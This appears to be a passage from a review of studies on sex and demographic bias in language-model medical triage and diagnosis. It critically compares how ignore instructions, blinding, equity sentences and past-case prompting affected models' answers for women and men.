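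The "every time" result in cardiology rests on very few patients. The 50 cases were spread over 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one or two, and the result mainly shows that the models repeat the same guess about the same case. The prompt also required a guess, which produced much of the apparent stereotyping. When Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed the models to abstain, GPT-4o mini did so in 100% of answers, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%.

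In one experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues tested the models on male and female versions of each case. The models listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the researchers combined the ten runs into one list for the woman and one for the man. At a temperature of 0.5, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

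These percentages make the lists look more different than they were. Tsintsiper and colleagues also measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six different diagnoses between them, so their index is 4/6, or 0.67. The averages at this temperature ran from 0.66 to 0.78, so a typical pair differed by about one diagnosis, or none.

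Tsintsiper and colleagues did not report a noise floor, the share of cases in which two lists for the same sex differ. They ran every prompt ten times, so they could have roughly estimated it. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of the 58% to 78% is due to sex.

The results at different temperatures give an indirect clue. The table shows the share of cases in which the woman's and the man's lists differed by at least one diagnosis.

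| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| deepseek-chat | 62% | 58% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 78% | 90% |

The patients were the same at every temperature, so the rise for Claude and GPT-4o mini comes mostly from randomness. More than half the lists still differed at 0.2, where randomness is much lower, and sex probably accounts for some of that. But even at a low temperature, a slight change can swap two diagnoses that are almost tied for fifth place.

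Nobody judged whether the man's or the woman's diagnosis list was more accurate, either. Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that the models have stable sex biases in clinical reasoning. Their evidence supports this well for the guesses about unnamed patients but not for the diagnosis lists.

### Mixed and null results

An early test of how a model judges coronary risk is now mainly of historical interest. In *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024) described pairs of patients, a woman and a man with the same type of chest pain, and asked GPT-4 which was more likely to have a blocked coronary artery. They chose the ages so that a European guideline gave both patients nearly the same probability, which made the women about 13 years older on average. GPT-4 picked the woman in all five pairs and cited her age. When the researchers added a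 psychiatric condition such as depression or schizophrenia, it picked the man in 14 of 25 pairs.

They suggest that stigma about mental illness might explain the shift. But the two patients had almost equal risk, so unbiased choices would split about evenly, and 14 to 11 is close to that. The five out of five for women is more unusual, since five unbiased choices would all favor the same sex about once in 16 attempts. The 25 psychiatric cases were also the same five pairs with five different conditions, and GPT-4 answered each case only once.

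*Evaluation of Gender Bias in the Evaluation of Synthetic Cardiovascular Disease Cases*, a 2025 preprint, tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma-2b, Phi and TinyLLaMA. The researchers generated 500 heart cases that were identical except for a randomly assigned sex and age. The models rated the likelihood of coronary disease, their own certainty and the usefulness of tests. The only notable difference between the sexes was that Gemma-2b expressed high certainty for 58% of women and 48% of men at the first visit, and this wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings differed far more between models than between women and men.

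The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect differences as small as 12.5 percentage points in a single model, or 7.2 points with all three combined. A smaller bias could have gone unnoticed. The models are also small, which makes them unlikely choices for a medical chatbot.

The largest null result comes from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) by Young and Matthews, who also ran the EQUITRIAGE audit. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations between 5 and 7 November 2026. The models included GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. Each model rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid. The patients were men and women of four races, and the researchers compared each group with White men on the same cases.

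With 1,386 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so Young and Matthews applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. None remained significant after it. Six passed a narrower correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The pooled comparison of women with men showed no consistent direction in the pain ratings.

Young and Matthews tested for differences and also for their absence, since failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they showed that all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less precise. In an experiment with six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the 50 cases, nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an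 opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer one to any other group more often.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) points the other way, though its results are not specifically about women. The study was a retest with GPT-5 (August 2025), using 500 emergency cases, each presented once without a label and once with each of 32 social and demographic labels. The questions covered urgency, further tests, treatment and mental-health assessment. GPT-5's answers varied by label at least as much as GPT-4o's had. The clearest effect was that GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, compared with 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups with GPT-4o. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them, so a single bias score would hide two opposite effects.

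### Whose bias the Bordeaux study measures

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, used a language model to test whether nurses' recorded triage decisions depended on the patient's sex. They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo 12B (July 2024), a general-purpose model, on about 72,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital to imitate the scores that nurses had recorded. It agreed with the nurses about as well as human triage staff agree with each other in published studies. Another model then rewrote a further 72,444 records with the patient's sex reversed, and the fine-tuned model scored both versions.

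The study therefore measures bias in the hospital's records, as reproduced by a model trained on them. It does not measure how Mistral NeMo would treat women without that training, or how a public chatbot would. Nobody observed the nurses at work, where they could also see and hear the patient.

The imitator changed its score in 8.4% of pairs. Based on the published breakdown, it rated the woman's version less urgent in about 4.8% of pairs and the man's in about 3.7%, a net skew against women of 1.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). When Guerra-Adames and colleagues repeated the procedure on records from the Boston hospital, 28.2% of pairs changed but the net skew was 2.2 points, so most of the changes cancelled out at both hospitals.

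Three further checks suggest that the skew came from the records. A smaller model trained only on Bordeaux records, with no general text, showed a similar imbalance towards less urgent scores for women, though the imbalance was smaller on the other measure. The skew was concentrated in decisions by female nurses and close to zero for male nurses. When the researchers retrained the Boston imitator without any mention of sex, the gap between women's and men's average scores fell from 0.033 to 0.0005 of a triage level.

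The share of changed answers can be misleading. When the researchers removed the sex field and changed only the wording of the notes, scores became more urgent on balance whether they turned a man into a woman (by 10.3 points) or a woman into a man (by 12.3). Being female can't explain both increases, so the rewriting itself, or its mismatch with the model's training text, must have moved many of the scores. Comparing the two directions removes most of this effect from the net skew, but not from the share of pairs that changed.

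The skew is small, and no clinicians re-triaged the patients to see which score was right. The study is still relevant to developers because a hospital that fine-tuned a triage assistant on its own records could build such a skew into the model's weights, and nothing in the system prompt would reveal it.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's gender changed the triage score in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Their pain audit found almost no effect. Many triage decisions are borderline, so a small influence can change them, whereas the pain cases had fairly obvious answers. In the six-case experiment, the case alone explained 86% to 100% of the variation in pain ratings, so the patient's identity could have little effect.

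How much a model's answers vary by demographic group also depends on the question within a task. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* describes a 2026 test of OpenEvidence, a medical AI that bases its answers on published literature and that many US doctors use. Across 20 demographic labels, its answers were consistent on triage, tests and treatment but differed sharply on mental-health screening. Omar also found the largest effects in mental health, and GPT-4o's tendency to rank anxiety higher for women is a milder version of the same problem. This could plausibly affect a woman with breathlessness and nausea, since both can be symptoms of a panic attack.

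Results vary as much between models as between tasks. In the pain audit, the share of White men who received the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A developer can't assume that a result for GPT-4o applies to GPT-5, or that a result for a model on a commercial service applies to a copy on a hospital's own computers.

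The way a case reveals the patient's sex can also create or hide a difference. Young and Matthews tested both explicit labels and names. When cases gave only names, one model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, whose pain was rated 7.67 on average, compared with 7.77 for Todd Walsh and between 7.73 and 7.83 for everybody else. With only one name per group, the audit might have reported a bias against White men. The effect was too small to test properly, but it is a reason to distrust any audit that changes the name and the sex together.

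A model's answers can also differ between runs of an identical prompt. In the pain audit, one model changed its pain rating in half of the repeated runs, while another did so about 5% of the time. Changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Lists of five diagnoses can differ in more ways than a single rating can, so this kind of baseline matters even more for the figures from Tsintsiper and colleagues. Krieger and colleagues largely avoided the problem by repeating their runs, but Achtari and colleagues could not because they asked each question only once.

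None of these results shows what a current chatbot would tell the woman with nausea, breathlessness and upper back pain. The best evidence of worse answers for women with heart disease is limited to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and eight hospital notes. The pain audit tested much newer models, but not on heart symptoms. Achtari's patients all had chest pain, and the 500 synthetic cases began with chest discomfort, so neither experiment included heart attacks without chest pain or discomfort, which the developer's line is supposed to catch.

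## Instructions to ignore sex, and removing it from the record

Young and Matthews tested both an ignore instruction and blinding in EQUITRIAGE, which they published in May 2026.

### How EQUITRIAGE worked

Young and Matthews drew 9,368 cases from about 407,000 visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The cases covered a range of urgency levels and eight groups of complaint. Each case gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain score and medications. The hospital's records contain no names, so they invented a first name that fitted each patient's sex and race. For 9,346 cases they wrote a second version with the opposite sex and a new name. They did not swap the other 22 because the complaint was specific to one sex, such as a problem with the ovaries or prostate.

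Five models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Each model rated every case four times, using a baseline prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, an ignore instruction, and the baseline prompt with a blinded record. The models gave 374,275 usable answers in total.

The models were not very good at the task to begin with. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the same level as the hospital's triage staff in 44.3% of cases. It put 1.6% of patients in the most urgent level, while the staff put 16.8% there. The written cases also omit much of what a triage nurse uses, such as how the patient looks and whether they can walk.

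### Chest pain under the baseline prompt

With the baseline prompt, two of the five models clearly tended to rate women as less urgent than men. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions of a case different urgency levels, it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash and close to 1 for the other three models.

In both models, the difference between the sexes was largest for chest pain. Gemini rated the woman less urgent 4.83 times as often as the man, and DeepSeek did so 9.10 times as often, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Some of this gap could reflect a real difference in risk, since ACS was far more common among the men than the women who phoned the French emergency line about chest pain. But a patient with chest pain needs an ECG quickly whether the risk is 9% or 24%. Young and Matthews describe the flips as disagreements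 between a model's answers, not estimates of harm, because nobody established which answer gave the correct urgency level.

Young and Matthews sorted complaints by keyword, so the woman in the running example would not have counted as a chest pain case. Nausea was classed as abdominal pain, shortness of breath as a respiratory complaint, and back pain as other pain. DeepSeek was also biased against women in those groups, though much less, with ratios between 2.00 and 2.41.

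Gemini's bias against women also varied with age. The ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45, which shows no bias against women, but 1.66 from 45 to 64 and 2.13 from 65 on. Doctors' record shows the opposite pattern. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalised with an MI died more than twice as often as men of the same age, a gap that had closed by about age 75. A prompt written to offset the known human bias may therefore target the wrong patients.

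### What the ignore instruction did

The ignore instruction told the model to disregard demographics, rely only on signs of clinical severity, and treat identical cases identically. The table shows its effect on the flip rate and the net skew, which is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did. The net skews are calculated from the flip rates and ratios that Young and Matthews report.

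| Model | Flip rate, baseline | Flip rate, ignore instruction | Net skew, baseline | Net skew, ignore instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.7 points against women | 0.6 against women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 4.4 against women | 4.1 against women |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 0.5 against men | 0.8 against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 0.5 against women | 4.2 against men |
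| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 1.8 against men | 1.0 against men |

The instruction came closest to succeeding with Gemini. The gap between women and men in the share given one of the two most urgent levels fell from 2.1 percentage points to 0.6, and the model agreed with the triage staff as often as before. But the flip rate did not change, so just as many answers still changed with the patient's sex and name. The flips were only split more evenly. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 67 flips went against women and 50 against men at baseline, compared with 61 and 56 with the instruction. A hospital that compared only the averages for women and men would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

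The instruction to ignore sex hardly affected DeepSeek, the model with the largest skew against women. Its chest pain results under the instruction might differ from its overall results, but the published breakdown by complaint covers only the baseline prompt.

Mistral's flip rate nearly tripled and GPT-4.1-Nano's nearly quadrupled. Young and Matthews conclude that a fairness instruction can make a model more sensitive to sex, possibly by drawing its attention to the details it is supposed to ignore. If so, developers who add one could be making the problem worse. But the results for the blinded cases give a reason to doubt this interpretation.

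### Two copies of the same text

In the appendix to EQUITRIAGE, the two versions of the Keisha and DeShawn case differ only in the line that blinding deletes, so after blinding the model receives identical text for both.

If a model gives two identical texts different levels, the patient's sex can't be the reason, so the flip rate for blinded pairs is a noise floor. Young and Matthews instead treat the remaining flips as evidence that blinding works for some models and fails or backfires for others.

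| Model | Flip rate, baseline | Flip rate, blinded | Flips against women for each flip against men, blinded (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 (0.71–2.20) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 (0.82–1.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |

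The last column supports the noise explanation. If the "female" and "male" versions are the same text, the flips should split evenly between them. They do, within the margin of error, in all five models. Gemini's 0.5% is also close to the 0.4% that Young and Matthews measured when they deliberately ran the same cases through it twice.

They had assumed that noise would stay below 5% because they set every model's randomness to zero. Even at that setting, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The services that host these models process many requests together, which can introduce tiny rounding differences. When two words are nearly tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

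Nearly all of Gemini's 11.7% baseline flip rate is a real response to the patient's details, as is perhaps half of GPT-4.1-Nano's 9.9%. Mistral's 12.7% is no higher than its noise, so there is no good evidence that it responded to sex. Nemotron gave different triage levels to the same blinded text more than half the time, which makes it unfit for triage regardless of how it treats women.

DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret. Its flip rate was the same with and without the patient's details, but its flips were not all noise, because chance would not produce 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Across all complaints, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%. If chance flips split evenly, they probably account for no more than about 7.6 of the 12.0 points. So DeepSeek was probably more consistent with the full record than with the blinded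 one, perhaps because a record without age or sex leaves more cases on the borderline between two urgency levels. A noise floor measured under one prompt can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Whether the instruction made models more sensitive to sex

Nobody ran the same cases twice under the ignore instruction, so its noise floor is unknown. Mistral's jump from 12.7% to 34.3% could mean that sex affected the model's answers more, but it looks more likely that the new prompt made them more erratic overall. Mistral's flips under the instruction fell almost evenly on women and men (1.05 to 1, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.12), as would be expected from noise.

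GPT-4.1-Nano is different because its flips under the instruction went against men more often than women, with 0.80 flips against women for every flip against men (0.75 to 0.85), a larger imbalance than chance would explain. The claim is partly right for this model, since the instruction did make its answers depend more on sex, but in the opposite direction, against men. The net skew of 4.2 points still leaves most of the 38.1% flip rate unexplained, and much of the rest may be instability.

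The two prompts also differed in more than the fairness sentences. The baseline prompt explains that level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least, and it asks for the level with a brief justification. The ignore prompt leaves out both. A model that isn't told to be brief may write a page of reasoning before it commits to a level, and each extra sentence gives two runs another chance to diverge. The chain-of-thought results fit this idea. That prompt asked for the reasoning first, and it raised the flip rate to between 46.9% and 63.9% in four of the five models. (The fifth, Gemini, put 93% of all patients in the most urgent level.)

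EQUITRIAGE does not establish that fairness instructions generally make models more sensitive to sex. A second run of a few hundred cases under each prompt would have distinguished between the two explanations. Under either explanation, a hospital can't use a model whose answers change for a third of its patients.

The same problem affects Young and Matthews's attempt to find out which details matter. They ran three extra versions of the cases on Gemini and DeepSeek, changing only the sex, changing only the name, or removing both but keeping age. DeepSeek's ratio of flips against women was 1.25 with age kept in and 1.00 under full blinding, and they attribute the difference to age. But the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical blinded texts, while the 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded text with the original, which still states the patient's sex. The difference between the ratios is therefore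 weak evidence that age matters.

Gemini's extra versions also went through a different online service from the originals. Its flip rate was between 18.0% and 19.2% whichever detail changed, higher than when sex and name changed together. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name steadies the model's answer, but a difference between the two services would be a simpler explanation for the higher rate. DeepSeek's runs all used one service. Changing only the word for the patient's sex produced a skew (1.57 to 1), while changing the name within the same sex did not (1.02 to 1).

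### The cost of blinding in accuracy

Young and Matthews measured accuracy as agreement with the level the hospital's staff chose. They used a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Model | Baseline | Ignore instruction | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.446 |
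| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.208 |

Blinding barely lowered Gemini's agreement with triage staff but halved Nemotron's, which was already modest. Nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from removing sex, because the deleted line also held the patient's age, and triage staff have good reasons to treat an 80-year-old's chest pain differently from a 20-year-old's. Agreement with staff is also a doubtful measure of triage quality. If the staff undertriaged women, a model that stopped copying them would agree with them less but triage better.

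### An instruction to disregard irrelevant details

A prompt can tell a model to ignore irrelevant facts without naming sex. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, asked models to imagine that the irrelevant facts of a case were different, and then to answer with those facts removed. The models had to determine which facts were irrelevant.

The study used two epilepsy cases. In one, a patient has had three seizures and normal scans, and the correct diagnosis is epilepsy. In the other, a patient has had a seizure despite taking medication, and the correct answer is to adjust the treatment. Each case had two versions with the same clinical facts, one about a well-off man, such as a banker from Texas, and one about a poor migrant woman in dirty clothes. Six models answered every version ten times with the instruction and ten times without,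 for 480 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the man and then for the woman.

| Model | Diagnosis, plain | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, plain | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
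| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |

On average the instruction helped. The accuracy gap between the two patients shrank from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment, and overall accuracy rose for both tasks. Most of the improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse at diagnosing the woman. Its treatment gap narrowed from 80 points to 10, but partly because it made more errors in treating the man.

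Two cases are weak evidence for any of this, and the reference answer may be debatable, since Claude Opus 4.5 gave a different diagnosis from it in all 20 of its plain runs. A worse flaw for the question of sex is that the affluent patient was always a man and the poor one always a woman, so the results can't separate the effect of sex from that of class, nationality or the smell of unwashed clothes. They do show that, in some recent models, adding one sentence can completely close a wide gap between two patients with the same clinical facts. EQUITRIAGE found no such effect, although its gaps were much smaller and its models were mostly smaller and cheaper.

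### Giving the model a similar past case

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, compared an ignore instruction with a more informative prompt. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, first-day data on 13,546 intensive care patients from the same Boston hospital and asked it to predict who would die there. About 14.5% of the patients died.

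The first of the four prompts was plain. The second told the model not to base predictions on age, sex or ethnicity, and the third added step-by-step reasoning to that instruction. The fourth described a similar past patient whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, and gave the actual outcome. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

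| Prompt | AUROC | Men's deaths missed | Women's deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.806 | 30.6% | 22.3% |
| Ignore instruction | 0.791 | 33.6% | 26.7% |
| Ignore instruction with reasoning | 0.785 | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| Similar past case | 0.873 | 25.9% | 25.6% |

The instruction to ignore sex narrowed the gap between men and women by about one point, but the model missed more deaths in both sexes. The past cases worked much better. They raised the AUROC to about the level of a conventional statistical model trained on the hospital's data (0.866), and the gap nearly disappeared.

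The gap closed partly because the model missed more of the women who died, 25.6% instead of 22.3%, while missing fewer of the men. Equal error rates can hide this kind of loss for one group. The figures also conflict with the same article's report that, with past cases, the model missed 15% of deaths overall. An overall rate has to lie between the men's rate and the women's, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or comes from a different cut-off. The AUROC is the safer result because it does not depend on a cut-off.

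Zhang and colleagues' method also uses sex explicitly. To find a similar past patient, their program first looked for one of the same sex and race and a similar age, then compared the clinical data. In one example, the model lowered an Asian man's predicted risk from 55% to 45% based on evidence that it tended to overestimate risk in non-White patients. The improvement may have little to do with fairness, because any relevant case with a known outcome might have helped, and they did not test past cases without the labels that marked them as biased. A clinic would also need several hundred of its own past cases with known outcomes, which takes much more work than adding one sentence to a prompt.

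### Tests outside medicine

Similar instructions have been tried on other tasks, and the wording seems to matter. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) had 23 models write short stories about a character with one fixed attribute, then counted the other attributes the models kept attaching to it, such as making administrative workers women. A request to write "with a focus on fairness and objectivity" made no measurable difference, producing 379 such associations against 393 for a neutral prompt. An instruction not to rely on stereotypes cut the number to 327, but the associations that human raters considered harmful fell only from 94 to 81, which could be chance.

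Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for pay and pricing advice for Indian technology workers, changing one demographic detail at a time. The recommended figures differed by 20.2% on average between otherwise identical prompts. Rewording the question also changed which groups the models favored, and in English no model kept a strongly stable order across the rewordings. A test that compares one fairness instruction with one plain prompt will therefore also pick up effects of wording unrelated to fairness.

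*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of older models, tested several debiasing prompts and found that none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. None of these results transfers directly to triage, but like the medical results, they show that an instruction that helps one model can fail to help another. A developer therefore has to test the instruction on the model that patients will use.

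### The case for and against blinding

Unlike an instruction, blinding doesn't require the developer to trust the model to obey, because the model can't respond to the patient's sex if nothing in the text points to it. The noise explanation supports this argument more strongly than Young and Matthews's own account does, because it means that blinding removed the direct effect of sex in all five of their models. The models differed in how consistent they were, and blinding doesn't make an inconsistent model more consistent.

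The effect of hiding a patient's sex depends on the model's task. When the model has to decide how urgently someone with sudden nausea, breathlessness and back pain needs help, the right advice is the same for women and men, so hiding the patient's sex does little harm. When it has to interpret a troponin level or an ECG, the limits differ by sex, and a model that doesn't know the patient's sex will misjudge some patients. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by having its laboratory system apply the right limit and send the model "above the limit" instead of the number.

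Other cases have no such workaround. A young woman with abdominal pain who feels faint may have an ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause fatal bleeding. A model that isn't told the patient's sex has less information pointing to that diagnosis. EQUITRIAGE can't show how often blinding would do this kind of harm. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits before they drew their cases, so their accuracy figures leave out many of the patients for whom sex matters most.

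Deleting sex is also easy only in a tidy record like EQUITRIAGE's. Chatbot users often reveal their sex in passing, and a list of medications can too. Young and Matthews cite Ethan Zhang's finding that such clues can trigger bias in a triage model even after the explicit details are removed. A program could rewrite the patient's message to remove the clues, but in the Bordeaux study the rewriting itself seemed to shift the scores.

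Blinding also doesn't remove bias that is already in the notes. Suppose a nurse records a man's complaint as "chest tightness" and the same complaint from a woman as "anxiety". With both names removed, the model will still rate her as less urgent. A counterfactual test won't catch this, because both versions of a case contain the same recorded complaint.

A developer can use different policies for different parts of the system. The chatbot could rate urgency from symptoms and age alone, and a separate step could then use the patient's sex to interpret test results and suggest diagnoses. That second step should be able to raise the urgency but not lower it. Otherwise it would reintroduce the problem Wong found in the headache cases, where a diagnosis more common in women came with less urgent advice.

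## Instructions to attend to groups or to state facts about them

Instead of blinding the model to patient groups, a developer can name them in the prompt, with either an attend instruction or a claim instruction. Young and Matthews tested neither in EQUITRIAGE, so the evidence comes from other studies, and most of it is about attend instructions.

### One added sentence about equity

Mardian and Liu took 500 questions from each of four medical question sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions, and the fourth, PubMedQA, presents a research abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe answer. Each of 47 models answered all 2,000 questions four times, first with the question alone and then with each of three sentences added after it. One was irrelevant ("avoid aerodynamic shortcuts that don't generalize"), one was a sensible medical sentence about evidence-based reasoning and common diagnostic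 errors, and one was about equity.

The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled each of the resulting 376,000 answers for demographic injection, meaning any mention of a patient attribute that the question had left out. A stricter model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rechecked the answers that looked most serious.

The equity sentence raised the injection rate from 0.7% to 33.1%, while the irrelevant one left it unchanged. The medical sentence is a stricter control because it matched the equity sentence in length and structure and was also about good practice. The equity sentence produced more injections than the medical one in every model, by a median factor of 18, so the models were responding to its subject and not just to the extra text.

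Most of the injections were harmless. Of all injections, 91% were general statements about a population, and 68% were correct and left the answer unchanged. More serious kinds were much rarer.

| What the answer contained | Share of all answers given with the equity sentence |
|---|---|
| Any injected demographic detail | 33.1% |
| A detail that changed the answer | 2.4% |
| Reasoning that relied on a stereotype | 0.90% |
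| A detail attached to the patient in the question | 0.71% |
| A factually incorrect detail | 0.28% |
| A detail attached to the patient that also changed the answer | 0.25% |

Mardian and Liu illustrate the harmful kind with a question about a 40-year-old woman who has a painless, growing swelling in her neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid and a normal result on a blood test for inflammation. The correct answer is silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid that clears up by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it for the plain question and with both control sentences. With the equity sentence, it considered disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question did not mention race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a chronic autoimmune disease. This is one hand-picked example, and the model might occasionally choose Hashimoto's for the plain question too.

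Two of the results are hard to reconcile. The equity sentence changed 2.4% of answers, 99.8% of them toward a wrong option, yet accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 24 changed answers but only eight fewer correct ones. If all 24 had been right before, about 16 other answers must have gone from wrong to right, which ordinary variation between runs could explain. If no other answers changed, only about eight of the 24 had been right, and the other 16 went from one wrong option to another.

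The count of 24 may also be too high. The labelling models judged whether a demographic detail had influenced the answer. When a model writes about race and then gets the question wrong, the detail looks influential even if the model would have failed anyway. That would explain why almost none of the changes were improvements, since random changes would sometimes produce the right answer.

The fall of 0.8 points is the safer estimate of the harm. Mardian and Liu give no accuracy figures for the control sentences, though, so part of the fall could come from adding any sentence at all. The experiment also could not detect a benefit, because it did not measure whether the sentence narrowed a gap between groups of patients, which is why developers add such sentences.

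Averaged over the 47 models, the injection rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the equity sentence. Wordy sentences about social determinants of health, such as income and access to care, most often led models to assign an attribute to the individual patient. The rate also varied by model, and the strongest models did not have the lowest rates. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 49%, compared with 19% for nine models with extra medical training. Mardian and Liu suspect that models treat the equity sentence as a request for content, so those that follow instructions best add the most.

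Race or ethnicity appeared in 61% of the injections and income or social class in 52%, and some contained both. Sex was not among the most common additions, which is unsurprising because the sample sentence names racial and ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ patients, and many exam questions already state the patient's sex. The 33.1% injection rate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a sentence about women. If the woman in the running example has already told the chatbot that she is a woman, it cannot inject her sex. The risk for her is that the model gives her sex too much weight, which an injection rate does not measure.

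### Heart disease handouts rewritten for women and men

In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, Khan and Vaidean (2026) tested a request that falls between an attend instruction and a claim instruction. They searched Google for "how to prevent a heart attack" and took seven handouts from organisations such as the Mayo Clinic, the UK's National Health Service (NHS) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They then had GPT-4, a model from 2023, rewrite each handout for a 55-year-old woman and for a 55-year-old man. The prompt for the women's versions asked for symptoms, risk factors and prevention advice specific to women "where clinically established", but it stated no facts, so GPT-4 had to supply them.

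Khan and Vaidean scored each text on a 10-point checklist of sex-specific content. The median score was 3 for the original texts, 10 for the women's versions and 7 for the men's. The CDC and NHS handouts contained nothing specific to either sex, and their women's versions scored 10 and 9. But much of the checklist repeats what the prompt asked for, so the scores mostly show that GPT-4 followed its instructions. The study did not otherwise check whether the added facts were correct.

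In the women's version of the NHS handout, GPT-4 referred to "less common" heart attack symptoms. Khan and Vaidean object that this treats men's symptoms as the norm and note that the prompt did not ask for such a comparison. The study's 2025 preprint, *The Promise and Peril of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, described the framing as "atypical", but the published article quotes "less common" and reports it in only one of the seven women's versions.

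The phrase is defensible if it compares symptoms with one another, since nausea is less common than chest pain in both women and men. But a patient could read it to mean that women's symptoms are strange, and cardiologists have much the same complaint about "atypical".

GPT-4 also added unrequested generalisations. Three of the women's versions described women as more prone to stress or more affected by it, while the matching men's versions had no such remark. One men's version claimed that men "bottle up emotions". The lines about stress are a particular problem in a handout on heart attacks because the women in the VIRGO interviews were already more likely than the men to have blamed stress for their symptoms.

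Khan and Vaidean treat these as examples from 14 texts and do not estimate how often such remarks occur. They also did not test a prompt that asked GPT-4 for a simpler version without mentioning sex, so it is unclear how much of the stereotyping came from the request for sex differences.

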